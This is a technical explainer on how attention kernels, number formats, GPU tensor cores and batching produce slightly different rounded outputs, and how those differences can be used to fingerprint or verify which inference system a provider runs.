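# Numerical differences between attention implementations and their use for inference verification

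## What a server computes and where rounding enters

Attention is the step in which a large language model combines information from different positions in a text. Several software libraries compute it from the same formula but return slightly different numbers. Computers round results to a limited number of digits, and each library adds up its intermediate results in its own order, so the rounding errors differ. The differences are usually tiny, but they pass through the rest of the model and occasionally change a word of the reply.

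These numerical differences bear on whether a customer can check a company's statement about how it runs a model. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download. Suppose one company states that it serves Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with certain software on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* that an attacker would also like to know what the company runs, since some serving programs have published security holes. In any such check, the provider runs the model and the verifier examines how the provider ran it. A customer acting as verifier has little evidence, because they send questions and see only the replies, while an auditor might also get the model's probabilities or records of the computation.

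### From prompt to reply

Wimbauer and colleagues asked this model, "Did England lose a game in the 1966 World Cup?" Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, handles such a request. The program first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with an ID number. It then puts the request in a queue, and a scheduler picks requests from the queue for the next step. In that step, the GPU runs a forward pass, which is one pass through all the layers of the model.

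Inside the model, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. A layer consists mainly of attention followed by a small neural network. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that everything apart from attention works on each position separately. "England" can therefore influence what the model computes at the end of the question only through attention.

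After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Under greedy decoding, the program picks the token with the highest logit. Otherwise, it divides the logits by a number called the temperature, applies softmax, and draws a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

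In the first pass, called prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, because they are known from the start. In each later pass, called decode, it processes one new token. This requires the "keys" and "values" (explained below) that attention computed for all the earlier tokens. The program stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, to avoid recomputing them on every pass. Kwon and colleagues calculate that for OPT-13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters, the cache takes 800 kilobytes per token, or up to 1.6 gigabytes for one request of 2,048 tokens. To manage this memory, they split the cache into small blocks that can be stored anywhere in the GPU's memory, an approach that became vLLM. *Does Execution Require Target KV Fidelity?* (2026) describes this layout as common in modern serving programs.

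Decoding one request at a time uses a GPU inefficiently, because the GPU must load all the weights to produce a single token. Serving programs therefore process many users' requests together in a batch, and vLLM can add new requests to the batch after every step. The request about England shares each forward pass with other users' requests, and the number of those requests can change from one step to the next.

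### The attention formula

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined attention as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. The product QKᵀ (the superscript T means that K's rows become columns) holds the dot product of every query with every key, a score for how much one position should draw on another. The layer divides these scores by √d, where d is the length of a query or key (64 in the original model), to keep them in a moderate range. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where training barely advances. The softmax turns each row of scores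 into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying these weights by V gives each position a weighted average of the values. A layer runs several of these computations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own learned matrices.

A model that writes text from left to right may not look ahead, so position i draws only on positions 1 to i. Written out for that one position, the formula becomes

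aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ·kₜ/√d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

where q, k and v are individual queries, keys and values, a is a weight, o is the output, and both t and j run from 1 to i.

The attention formula contains three sums. The dot product adds d terms, a fixed number. The softmax denominator and the final weighted average each add i terms, so each has 10,000 terms at position 10,000. The formula does not fix the order of addition. The plain implementation, eager attention, computes the whole table of scores, then the softmax, then the average. FlashAttention, a faster library, processes the keys and values in blocks and keeps running totals, a method called online softmax. In exact arithmetic, both would give the same answer.

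### Engine, attention backend and GPU

Wimbauer and colleagues divide an inference system into three layers. The top layer is the inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, which batches requests and manages the cache. The middle layer is the attention backend, the library that computes attention, such as FlashAttention, FlashInfer or Triton attention. It consists of one or more kernels, which are programs that run on the GPU. The bottom layer is the GPU.

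A provider that names its engine hasn't necessarily identified the attention backend, because the engine often chooses it. According to the vLLM documentation page *Attention Backend Feature Support*, vLLM uses the first backend on a priority list that fits the model and the hardware. For standard attention, the list begins with FlashAttention on NVIDIA's Ampere and Hopper GPUs (the A100 and H100 generations) and with FlashInfer on the newer Blackwell generation. FlashAttention is itself several programs, with version 2 the default on Ampere, version 3 on Hopper and version 4 on Blackwell. On AMD GPUs, the default as of March 2026 was Triton attention (vLLM, 2026). The same command can therefore start different attention programs on two machines, even if nobody chose a different backend.

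### Number formats and the order of addition

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant binary digits multiplied by a power of two. Language models mostly run in BF16, a 16-bit format. FP16 also has 16 bits but divides them differently, and FP32 has 32. The digits and ranges below come from *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023), and the last column is calculated from the number of digits.

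| Format | Significant binary digits | Largest number | Gap between neighbours from 256 to 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 |
| FP16 | 11 | 65,504 | 0.25 |
| FP32 | 24 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00003 |

Some authors give BF16 7 binary digits and FP16 10 because they leave out the first digit, which the formats do not store and which is 1 for all but the very smallest numbers. BF16 gives up precision to keep the range of FP32. Boldo and colleagues cite experiments at Google suggesting that a narrow range harms neural network training more than low precision does.

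The gap between neighbouring representable numbers doubles at every power of two. Between 256 and 512, for example, BF16 can represent only even integers. The exact result of an addition often falls between two representable numbers, so the computer has to round it to one of them. When the result lies exactly halfway, the usual rule is to choose the neighbour whose last binary digit is even, which *Accuracy and Stability Chapter 2* calls "round to even".

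Floating-point addition is not associative, so the grouping of the terms can change the sum. For example, in BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. In the first case, 256 + 1 is 257, which is halfway between the neighbouring BF16 values 256 and 258 and rounds to 256, the one with the even significand. Adding the second 1 rounds to 256 again. In the second case, 1 + 1 is exactly 2, and 256 + 2 is exactly 258.

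More digits make the problem rarer but don't remove it. FP16 handles this example correctly but fails in the same way at 2,048, and FP32 does so at 16,777,216. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders. In BF16 the sum is about 1.008 when the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 otherwise, while FP32 gives the same bits in both orders. But the order of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 changes the last digits even in FP32.

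GPUs usually add long sums in a higher precision than BF16. In the kernels that *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduces in software, the hardware multiplies BF16 numbers, adds the products in FP32, and rounds the result to BF16 when writing it to memory. Changing the order of addition therefore first changes the low digits of the FP32 sum, and the final rounding often removes the difference. But if one order gives 256.9999 and another gives 257.0001, the stored results are 256 and 258, which are adjacent BF16 values, and the next layer starts from different inputs.

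Wimbauer and colleagues ran the question about England on three systems, using the same model in BF16 with greedy decoding. SGLang with FlashAttention on an A100 gave "Yes" a probability of 0.38 and "No" 0.62. SGLang with FlashInfer on an H100 gave both 0.50. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own engine, with FlashInfer on an H100 gave "Yes" 0.56 and "No" 0.44, reversing the first system's answer. Converted back into logits, the lead of "Yes" over "No" is −0.5, 0 and +0.25. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so the systems probably rounded the logits themselves to BF16, in which case they differ by only a few rounding steps. The example does not isolate the effect of attention, because both the backend and the GPU change between the first system and the second.

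### Deterministic and invariant

Determinism and invariance are easy to confuse. A computation is deterministic if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same bits. It is invariant to a condition, such as batch size, if changing that condition doesn't change the bits.

The confusion has affected explanations of why a model's replies vary at temperature zero. Yuan and colleagues wrote that the order in which a GPU's thousands of concurrent threads execute can change the order of addition, and so the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes that this happens in ordinary inference. Its test multiplied the same two BF16 matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got identical bits every time. The kernels of a normal forward pass fix their order of addition in advance, but the order may differ between batch sizes,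 and the customer neither controls nor sees the batch. When Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large Qwen model, it got 80 different replies.

Cankaya's measurements support this account. With both vLLM and the Transformers library, repeated runs agreed to the last bit when the GPU model, software versions, weight format, batch size and division of work among GPUs were fixed. The exceptions came from certain kernels for weights compressed to integers, where threads add to a shared total in the order they arrive. Most language model servers are thus deterministic but not invariant, and a verifier who knew all the conditions could in principle repeat the computation exactly.

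A computation can be invariant to some changes and not others, and invariance tends to make it slower. One NVIDIA library lets programmers choose how reproducible its sums are. The default setting guarantees the same bits from run to run on the same GPU. A stricter setting guarantees the same bits across different GPUs, but takes 20 to 30 percent longer on large problems on an H200.

### Two uses for the differences

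A verifier can use the numerical differences to identify an unknown system. The verifier sets up reference systems with known components, sends the same prompts to them and to the provider's server, and looks for the closest match. Wimbauer and colleagues do this using only the text of the replies. The method needs a working reference system for every candidate, which they consider infeasible for the proprietary systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

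The other use is to check a provider's claim about what system it ran. The verifier recomputes some of the outputs and compares them with the provider's. It can accept small discrepancies as rounding, or recreate the provider's conditions and require identical bits. Cankaya argues for identical bits because he has a hostile setting in mind, such as an agreement between rival states to restrain AI development. A provider in that setting could use any discrepancies the verifier tolerates to smuggle out information or hide extra computation.

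Invariance limits both uses. If two configurations give identical bits for every request, they belong to the same equivalence class and cannot be distinguished by their outputs. Cankaya notes that a provider with batch-invariant kernels no longer needs to record how many requests it processed together, but the verifier can no longer detect that number from the outputs.

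## How attention implementations round differently

FlashAttention and eager attention round different intermediate results. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) describes the original FlashAttention as a speedup "with no approximation", which is correct in exact arithmetic.

### The online softmax

A single query has scores s₁, s₂, … against the keys (already divided by √d), and the corresponding values are v₁, v₂, …. Exponentiating large scores causes overflow, since exp(89) exceeds the largest FP32 number. Programs therefore find the largest score, m, and subtract it from every score. This multiplies each exponential and their sum by exp(−m), so the softmax weights stay the same.

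Eager attention can do this directly, because it has the whole table of scores. For a text of 10,000 tokens the table has 100 million entries per head. FlashAttention never stores that table, so it doesn't know the overall maximum until it reaches the last block. It works with a provisional maximum and keeps three running quantities for each query:

- m, the largest score so far
- l, the sum of exp(sⱼ − m) over the keys so far
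- O, the sum of exp(sⱼ − m)vⱼ over the keys so far

Suppose the next block contains a larger score, so that the maximum rises from m to m′. The terms already in l and O refer to the old maximum. Since exp(sⱼ − m′) = exp(m − m′) × exp(sⱼ − m), multiplying both totals by exp(m − m′) corrects all their terms at once. The update is

l′ = exp(m − m′) l + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − m′)

O′ = exp(m − m′) O + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − m′)vⱼ

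where j runs over the keys of the new block. If the maximum does not rise, the factor is 1. After the last block, l is the full softmax denominator and O is the full weighted sum, both relative to the true maximum, and O/l is the attention output.

### Where each version rounds

The table compares a typical eager implementation with FlashAttention-2, both with BF16 inputs. The right-hand column follows Cankaya, who identified each rounding step of version 2.8.3 to reproduce it in software.

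| Step | Eager attention | FlashAttention-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Adds in FP32, then stores each score in BF16 | Keeps the scores in FP32 |
| Exponentials | FP32 | FP32, as powers of two |
| Sum of exponentials | FP32, over the whole row | FP32, block by block, with rescaling |
| Weights | Divides by the sum, then rounds to BF16 | Rounds to BF16 without dividing |
| Weighted sum of values | FP32, starting from zero | FP32, added to the running total O |
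| Normalisation | Already done | Divides O by l in FP32 |
| Output | Rounds to BF16 | Rounds to BF16 |

Storing the scores in BF16 causes the largest errors in eager attention when the scores are large. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a stored score can be off by about 0.03 and its exponential by about 3 percent. If the program multiplies by 1/√d as a separate step, it may round the scores a second time. This adds no error for d = 64, where the factor is exactly 1/8, but it can for d = 128, where the factor is not a power of two.

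Eager attention and FlashAttention both have to round the weights, because the GPU's matrix units (tensor cores) take BF16 inputs when they multiply the weights by the values. Eager attention rounds after dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and FlashAttention rounds before. For example, suppose the scores are 0, −1 and −2, which BF16 represents exactly, and the values are 1, −1 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 0.36788 and 0.13534, and their sum is 1.50321.

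| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Result before the last rounding | Output in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.66524 | 0.24473 | 0.09003 | 0.51054 | 0.51171875 |
| Eager | 0.6640625 | 0.2451171875 | 0.08984375 | 0.50879 | 0.5078125 |
| FlashAttention | 1 | 0.3671875 | 0.1357421875 | 0.51127 | 0.51171875 |

In the last row, the weighted sum is 1 − 0.3671875 + 0.1357421875 = 0.76855, and dividing by 1.50321 gives 0.51127. The FlashAttention output is this value correctly rounded to BF16. The eager output is one BF16 step lower, which is a difference of 0.00390625 in this range.

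Whether it is more accurate to round the attention weights before or after normalizing them depends on the values. If the values are 0, 1 and 0, the exact output is the second weight, 0.24473, and the nearest BF16 number is 0.2451171875. Eager attention returns that number. FlashAttention divides 0.3671875 by 1.50321, gets 0.24427, and returns 0.244140625, which is one BF16 step too low.

The rounded weights also no longer add up to one. In the example, the eager weights add up to 0.9990. FlashAttention sums the unrounded exponentials to get l but multiplies the values by the rounded ones, so its effective weights add up to 0.9998. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) checked 295,008 rows of attention probabilities after rounding them to BF16 and found sums that differed from one by up to 0.0034.

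### Block size and splitting

The block size changes the order of addition. It also changes which numbers the kernel rounds, because FlashAttention computes each weight relative to the maximum score so far. Suppose the keys of the example arrive in the opposite order, with scores −2, −1 and 0 and values 0, 1 and 0. If one block holds all three keys, the kernel rounds the middle weight to 0.3671875, as before, and returns 0.244140625. With blocks of one key, each new score is the new maximum, so every weight is exactly 1 when the kernel casts it to BF16, which causes no rounding error. Rescaling in FP32 then makes the middle weight almost exactly 0.36788, and the output is 0.2451171875. Real blocks hold many more keys (typically 64 or 128), but the same thing happens whenever the maximum rises between blocks.

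Splitting has a similar effect. During decode there is only one new query per request, and a kernel that worked through a long text block by block would leave most of the GPU idle. Many kernels therefore give different parts of the key sequence to different processors. Each processor computes its own m, l and O, and a final step merges them. For two parts A and B, with m the larger of the two maxima,

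l = exp(m_A − m) l_A + exp(m_B − m) l_B

and O follows the same rule. In the original order of the example, with values 0, 1 and 0, an unsplit kernel returns 0.244140625. If one processor takes the first key and another takes the remaining two, the second processor's maximum is −1, the middle weight is exactly 1, and the merged output is 0.2451171875. Some kernels also normalise each part before merging, which adds more roundings. The number of parts usually depends on the workload, so one kernel can produce several versions of the same result.

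### Exponentials

GPUs have an instruction for powers of two but not for powers of e. Attention kernels therefore multiply the scores by log₂ e, about 1.4427, usually in the same step as the division by √d, and compute 2ˣ. The instruction uses lookup tables built into the chip. Cankaya found that its results can differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last FP32 digit, and recorded its output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table.

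*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach et al., 2026) reports a maximum relative error of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the instruction across four million random inputs. Casting to BF16 usually removes errors this small, because the rounding alone causes errors of up to 3.9 × 10⁻³.

FlashAttention-4 computes some of its exponentials differently, for reasons of speed. On NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU, each processor can do 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. The previous generation had half the matrix speed and the same number of exponentials, so the exponentials have become a bottleneck. Zadouri and colleagues relieve it by computing a share of them with ordinary multiplications and additions. They split x into a whole number n and a fraction f between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 2ⁿ only changes the exponent bits of a floating-point number. For 2ᶠ they use a cubic polynomial,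 whose coefficients appear in a companion post, *FlashAttention-4*:

2ᶠ ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

At f = 0.5, the polynomial gives 1.41409, and the true value of 2^f is 1.41421. Both round to 1.4140625 in BF16. The polynomial's maximum relative error, 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, is about 600 times that of the hardware instruction but far below the rounding error of BF16.

Frye, Wang and Feng, in *We reverse-engineered Flash Attention 4*, are nearly right to conclude from the code that the polynomial matches the hardware for BF16 values. Zadouri and colleagues report that the two agree to within one BF16 step on 99 percent of inputs. The polynomial's average error is about a hundredth of a BF16 step, so about one weight in a hundred should round to the neighbouring BF16 number. The kernel uses the polynomial for only 10 to 25 percent of the entries in a row, so perhaps one or two weights in a thousand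 change.

The share of exponentials that FlashAttention-4 computes with a polynomial is a tuning parameter. Frye and colleagues found that the September 2025 code used the polynomial only for smaller head sizes and stopped using it for the last few blocks. Two releases of FlashAttention-4 could therefore round differently even if the algorithm stayed the same.

### Deciding when to rescale

FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3 rescale l and O whenever the maximum rises. FlashAttention-4 rescales them only if the maximum has risen by more than 8 in base-2 units, a factor of 256. Otherwise it keeps the old maximum as its reference, and the new weights can exceed 1. The final division by l cancels the reference, so both rules give the same result in exact arithmetic. According to Frye and colleagues, Dao said in a talk that the FlashAttention-4 rule cuts the number of rescalings by a factor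 of ten.

The rule can change the output in BF16. With the scores again in the order −2, −1, 0, blocks of one key, and the original values 1, −1 and 1, FlashAttention-2 raises its maximum twice, casts three weights of exactly 1, and returns 0.51171875. With the FlashAttention-4 rule, the reference stays at −2 because each rise is only 1.44 in base-2 units. The weights are then 1, 2.71828 and 7.38906, which round to 1, 2.71875 and 7.375. The weighted sum is 5.65625, l is 11.10734, and the output is 0.5078125, one BF16 step below FlashAttention-2's.

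FlashAttention-4 also adds up l in a different order. On Hopper GPUs, four threads share each row of scores in an interleaved pattern. In Zadouri and colleagues' Blackwell kernel, a single thread handles each row.

*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a newer kernel that subtracts a fixed number instead of a running maximum, which removes the rescaling when every query can see every key. When queries see only earlier keys, as in text generation, the kernel takes its reference from the first block and has a recovery procedure if this fails. It also approximates the exponential directly in BF16. On a B200 it ran 7.3 percent faster than FlashAttention-4 on average, although the forward pass for text generation was 1.5 percent slower. Anyone who fingerprints attention backends will have to keep up with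 such changes.

### Fused multiply-add and the running totals

A GPU can compute a × b + c in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once, whereas separate multiplication and addition round twice. Programmers often leave this choice to the compiler. Cankaya found that in FlashAttention-2's update of l, NVIDIA's compiler fuses the multiplication that rescales the old sum with the addition of the first new weight. This fusion isn't visible in the formula or the source code, and another compiler version could produce different instructions.

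Another fused operation can visibly affect the output when scores are very large. To compute the exponent for a score x, FlashAttention-2 and 3 multiply x by a constant a and subtract m × a, where m is the largest score. They round m × a beforehand, but the fused instruction multiplies and subtracts in one step, without rounding x × a separately. The exponent for the largest score should therefore be exactly zero, but the rounding error of m × a is left over. This error is less than a millionth when the scaled score is about 10, but can reach 0.004 when it is about 100,000, which is enough to change the output. According to Chen and colleagues, PyTorch developers traced failures with extreme scores to this instruction in 2024. FlashAttention-2 then gained an optional fix, which is off by default, and FlashAttention-3 never got it.

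The precision of the running totals matters more than any single fused instruction. FlashAttention-2 keeps the running totals l and O in FP32, and Cankaya found that it has the tensor cores add each new block's products directly to O. How a tensor core rounds the result depends on the current size of O and on the GPU generation. Storing O in BF16 after each block would add a much larger error every time.

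### Differences between the backends

| Backend | What sets its rounding apart |
|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | Hardware exponentials; fused scaling and subtraction unless the user turns on the fix |
| FlashAttention-3 | Same softmax steps without the option of the fix; Hopper matrix instructions |
| FlashAttention-4 | Polynomial for some exponentials; rescales only after a large rise in the maximum; one thread per row |
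| PyTorch SDPA | Selects one of several kernels, including an eager version and NVIDIA's cuDNN |
| FlexAttention | PyTorch compiles a blockwise kernel for the user's own masking rule |
| Triton attention | Block sizes chosen for each GPU; code compiled for each GPU |
| FlashInfer | Its own CUDA kernels, partly in binary form; splits and merges long key sequences |
| TensorRT-LLM | An engine, so the rounding depends on the attention backend it calls |

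Chen and colleagues compared several attention implementations on one H200 GPU with identical inputs. They constructed 96 cases in which the first query can attend to only one key, so attention should return that key's value unchanged. FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3 both returned a wrong value in the same six cases. PyTorch's kernels were correct in all 96, and cuDNN was correct in all 48 that it could run. One of those PyTorch kernels is called "flash" but rounds differently from the FlashAttention library, so knowing that a provider uses "flash attention" is not enough to reproduce its outputs.

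FlashAttention-2 and 3, however, had very similar gradient errors in this comparison. On eight sets of inputs from a real training run, their relative errors differed by less than 3 × 10⁻⁸. This suggests that the two versions would be hard to tell apart on the same GPU, though Chen and colleagues did not report whether the outputs were identical bit for bit. In practice, the versions often run on different GPUs, which adds further numerical differences.

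FlexAttention and SDPA can also produce close results. In a PyTorch forum post, *Numerical Discrepancy Between torch.nn.attention.flex_attention and F.scaled_dot_product_attention*, a user compared them in a 24-layer model in BF16. When the model ran normally, the outputs drifted apart from layer to layer. The user then gave both versions the same inputs at every layer. With a 145-token text, 13 of the 24 layers gave identical results, while with a 2,102-token text the layers differed slightly almost everywhere, by less than 0.0001 on average. The longer text needs many more blocks (FlexAttention used blocks of 128 tokens), so there are more sums to reorder. The user did not establish which of SDPA's kernels had run.

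Triton attention shows why a backend's name may not determine its arithmetic. Triton is a language for writing GPU programs that run on both NVIDIA and AMD hardware. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in vLLM. Like FlashAttention-2, it uses the online softmax and delays the division to the end. But it consists of three kernels, and it chooses block sizes by rules based on the GPU and the workload. The developers find good settings by timing many variants and keeping the fastest. The same source code can therefore add and round differently on two machines, and a new release with better settings can change the output bits even if the algorithm is the same.

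A verifier can't learn how FlashInfer rounds from its code alone and has to run it. Ringlein and colleagues describe it as only partly open source and dependent on many proprietary binaries. A verifier also has to run TensorRT-LLM, which called FlashInfer in the World Cup example of the previous section.

### Attention with fewer bits

All the differences so far come from evaluating the exact formula on the same BF16 inputs. Other kernels store the inputs or the weights in fewer bits to save time or memory. FlashAttention-3 supports FP8, an 8-bit format, and a family of kernels called SageAttention uses 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. For Blackwell GPUs, *MpFA* (2026) describes kernels with 4-bit queries and keys and 8-bit values, and *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) uses 4-bit floating point to run up to 2.13 times as fast as BF16.

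Deviations are larger in FP8, whose most precise common version has 4 significant binary digits. In the example with values 0, 1 and 0, rounding to FP8 changes the middle weight from 0.36788 to 0.375, and the output becomes 0.2490234375. This is four BF16 steps above the correct result, while FlashAttention in BF16 was one step off. But with the original values 1, −1 and 1, the errors of the FP8 weights nearly cancel and the output is 0.5078125, the same as eager attention in BF16, so a single output value can fail to distinguish even very different kernels.

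*Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) separates deviation caused by compression from deviation caused by differences in kernel arithmetic. Calver's system stores keys as 8-bit integers and values as 4-bit integers. For each block and each key component, it divides the range from the smallest to the largest number into 255 equal steps, so rounding moves a key component by at most half a step. If the range is −8 to 8, half a step is 0.031. By comparison, FP16 numbers near 1 have a rounding error of at most 0.0005. Calver compares the outputs of his kernel with compressed data, his kernel with the original FP16 data, and PyTorch's standard kernel with the same FP16 data. The first two outputs differ only because of compression, and the last two differ only because the kernels do the arithmetic differently.

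His system also computes an error bound at every step and can switch back to PyTorch's standard attention when the compressed version looks unreliable. A server that worked this way could change its arithmetic partway through a reply, which would make it harder to match to one reference system.

Cankaya roughly ranks these effects based on experiments with whole models. Number format and compression have the largest effect, followed by the choice between eager attention, SDPA and FlashAttention, then the GPU model, then batch size. The effects are approximately additive, so correcting one mismatch in his software reproduction always reduced the remaining error. This ranking is encouraging for a verifier who wants to identify the attention backend, but it comes from a limited set of models and NVIDIA GPUs, and he does not give the size of each effect.

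### Repeatable errors and biased errors

Golden, Hsia and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure how far FlashAttention deviates from eager attention in *Is Flash Attention Stable?*. The released kernel accepted only FP16 and BF16, so they wrote their own version with an adjustable number format and checked it against the original. They tested it on random queries, keys and values, using eager attention in FP64 as the reference. In BF16, FlashAttention's largest deviation from this reference was about ten times that of eager attention. FlashAttention's deviation grew with sequence length and shrank with larger blocks. They attribute this to rescaling, since more blocks mean more multiplications and more opportunities to round.

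The tenfold deviation is not a good estimate for today's servers. The released kernels rescale in FP32, which should add very little error. The deviation would make sense if the version that produced it kept the running totals in BF16. Later measurements also point to small errors. Chen and colleagues found a relative output error of 0.0019 in one layer of a model trained with FlashAttention-3, and rounding an exact result to BF16 produces an average error of about 0.0014 by itself.

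Golden and colleagues also trained an image-generating model with each kind of attention. The two models' weights drifted apart, but 2 to 5 times less than when the same model was trained once in FP16 and once in FP32. The drift was also no faster than between two models that started from different random weights.

For fingerprinting, a rounding error is systematic if the same kernel makes the same error every time it gets the same input. Rounding errors are biased if they tend to go in one direction across many inputs. The errors in the worked example are systematic but not biased, because FlashAttention's result is always one step above eager attention's for the values 1, −1 and 1, and always one step below it for 0, 1 and 0.

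Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, studied a small GPT-2 model whose training collapsed when it used FlashAttention in BF16. Removing the rescaling by making the block as long as the whole text did not prevent the collapse, so the mechanism that Golden and colleagues suspected was not the cause here. The problem arose in the weighted sum of the values. In some rows, several keys shared the maximum score and had weights of exactly 1, so the products equaled the values, which were mostly negative in the affected components. Adding these numbers repeatedly produced sums that BF16 rounded away from zero. In one step, for example, the exact sum was −4.70399 and the stored result was −4.71875. Weights below 1 usually give products with more varied digits, whose rounding errors fall in both directions.

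Qiu and Yao changed the number subtracted before the exponential so that no weight was exactly 1, and training became stable. This supports their explanation, since the change makes no difference in exact arithmetic. The explanation has held up better than the fix. When Chen and colleagues used the fix to train a larger model, with 450 million parameters, the subtracted number became so large that many weights were nearly zero, and the model stopped improving. They attribute their own training failure partly to the fused multiply-add and partly to rounding in the gradient calculation, which is not part of inference.

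A verifier has to compare outputs prompt by prompt, because the signed differences between two backends could average to nearly zero over many prompts even if each difference is perfectly repeatable.

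## Hardware, batch size and other sources of numerical difference

The GPU model, the number of requests in a batch, the library versions and the division of work among several GPUs also change a model's numerical results, mostly through the matrix multiplications around attention. A verifier who finds a deviation from a reference system has to consider all of these causes. A different batch size can be mistaken for a different attention backend, or can hide the difference between two backends.

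### How tensor cores add

Each entry of a matrix product is a dot product, a long sum of products. Tensor cores compute it in pieces, adding a fixed number of products at a time to the running total. NVIDIA doesn't publish the exact arithmetic, so Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, and Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked it out by feeding the hardware specially chosen numbers. For BF16 and FP16 inputs with an FP32 total, a tensor core does the following:

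1. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total, and shifts the other numbers to line up with it.
3. It cuts off all binary digits beyond a fixed position, without rounding.
4. It adds the shifted numbers as integers. This step is exact, so the order within the group doesn't matter.
5. It converts the sum to FP32, again cutting off the extra digits.

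The size of the group and the number of digits kept depend on the GPU generation.

| GPU | Products added at once | Binary digits kept after the point |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, H200, B200 | 16 | 25 |

*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) gives 24, 25 and 26 bits for the V100, A100 and H100. These values match the table if the digit before the point is included.

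The grouping alone can change a result. Suppose that the first of sixteen products is 1, the second is 2⁻²⁴, the ninth is −1, and the others and the running total are zero. The H100 adds all sixteen at once, so 1 and −1 cancel and it returns the correct answer, 2⁻²⁴. The A100 adds the first eight and gets 1 + 2⁻²⁴, which has too many digits for FP32, so it truncates the sum to 1. Adding the other eight then gives 0. Software controls which numbers go into each instruction, but not how the GPU groups them within it.

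These findings are well supported. Xie and colleagues compared their software model with the hardware on more than a million random sets of inputs per instruction, and every bit matched except in the encoding of some invalid results. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) found the same groups of eight and sixteen with its own tests.

By the steps above, the dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) should be 0 on both an L40S and an A100, because the last digit kept next to 65,504 is worth about 0.002 and each product of 0.001 is smaller than that. *Hawkeye*, however, reports 0 on the L40S but 0.0020 on the A100. Badash and colleagues themselves found that the tensor cores of these two generations work alike, and Khattak and Mikaitis agree for 16-bit inputs. The A100 result probably came from a calculation that did not use the tensor cores in this way.

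AMD's equivalent units follow different rules, which also changed between generations. Xie and colleagues found that the MI250X adds 16-bit products in pairs with ordinary FP32 additions, while the newer MI300X adds several at once, as NVIDIA's units do, but rounds down when it adds the running total. Rounding down makes negative numbers more negative. In FP16, 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001 gives −0.25 on the MI300X and 0 on hardware that truncates toward zero.

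The H100 and the B200 have the same tensor-core arithmetic for BF16, so a provider that moves a BF16 model from one to the other does not change that arithmetic, although the engine may choose different kernels. Moving an FP8 model does change it, because the H100's native FP8 instruction keeps only 13 binary digits after the point, while the B200 keeps 25.

### GPU differences that come from software

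Wimbauer and colleagues illustrate hardware differences with two 100 × 100 matrices, A and B. Every entry of A is 0.02 and every entry of B is 0.005. The trace of AᵀB (the sum of its diagonal) is a sum of 10,000 products of 0.0001, so it equals exactly 1. In FP32, an A100 returned 0.99999994, one FP32 step below 1, and an H100 returned 0.99999905, sixteen steps below.

Wimbauer and colleagues did not trace the cause, but both GPUs probably used their ordinary FP32 units, and the software ordered the additions differently. Tensor cores are probably not the cause. When they multiply FP32 numbers directly, they use only the first 11 significant bits. Shortening 0.02 and 0.005 to 11 bits would have shifted the result by at least 0.0004, hundreds of times more than either error.

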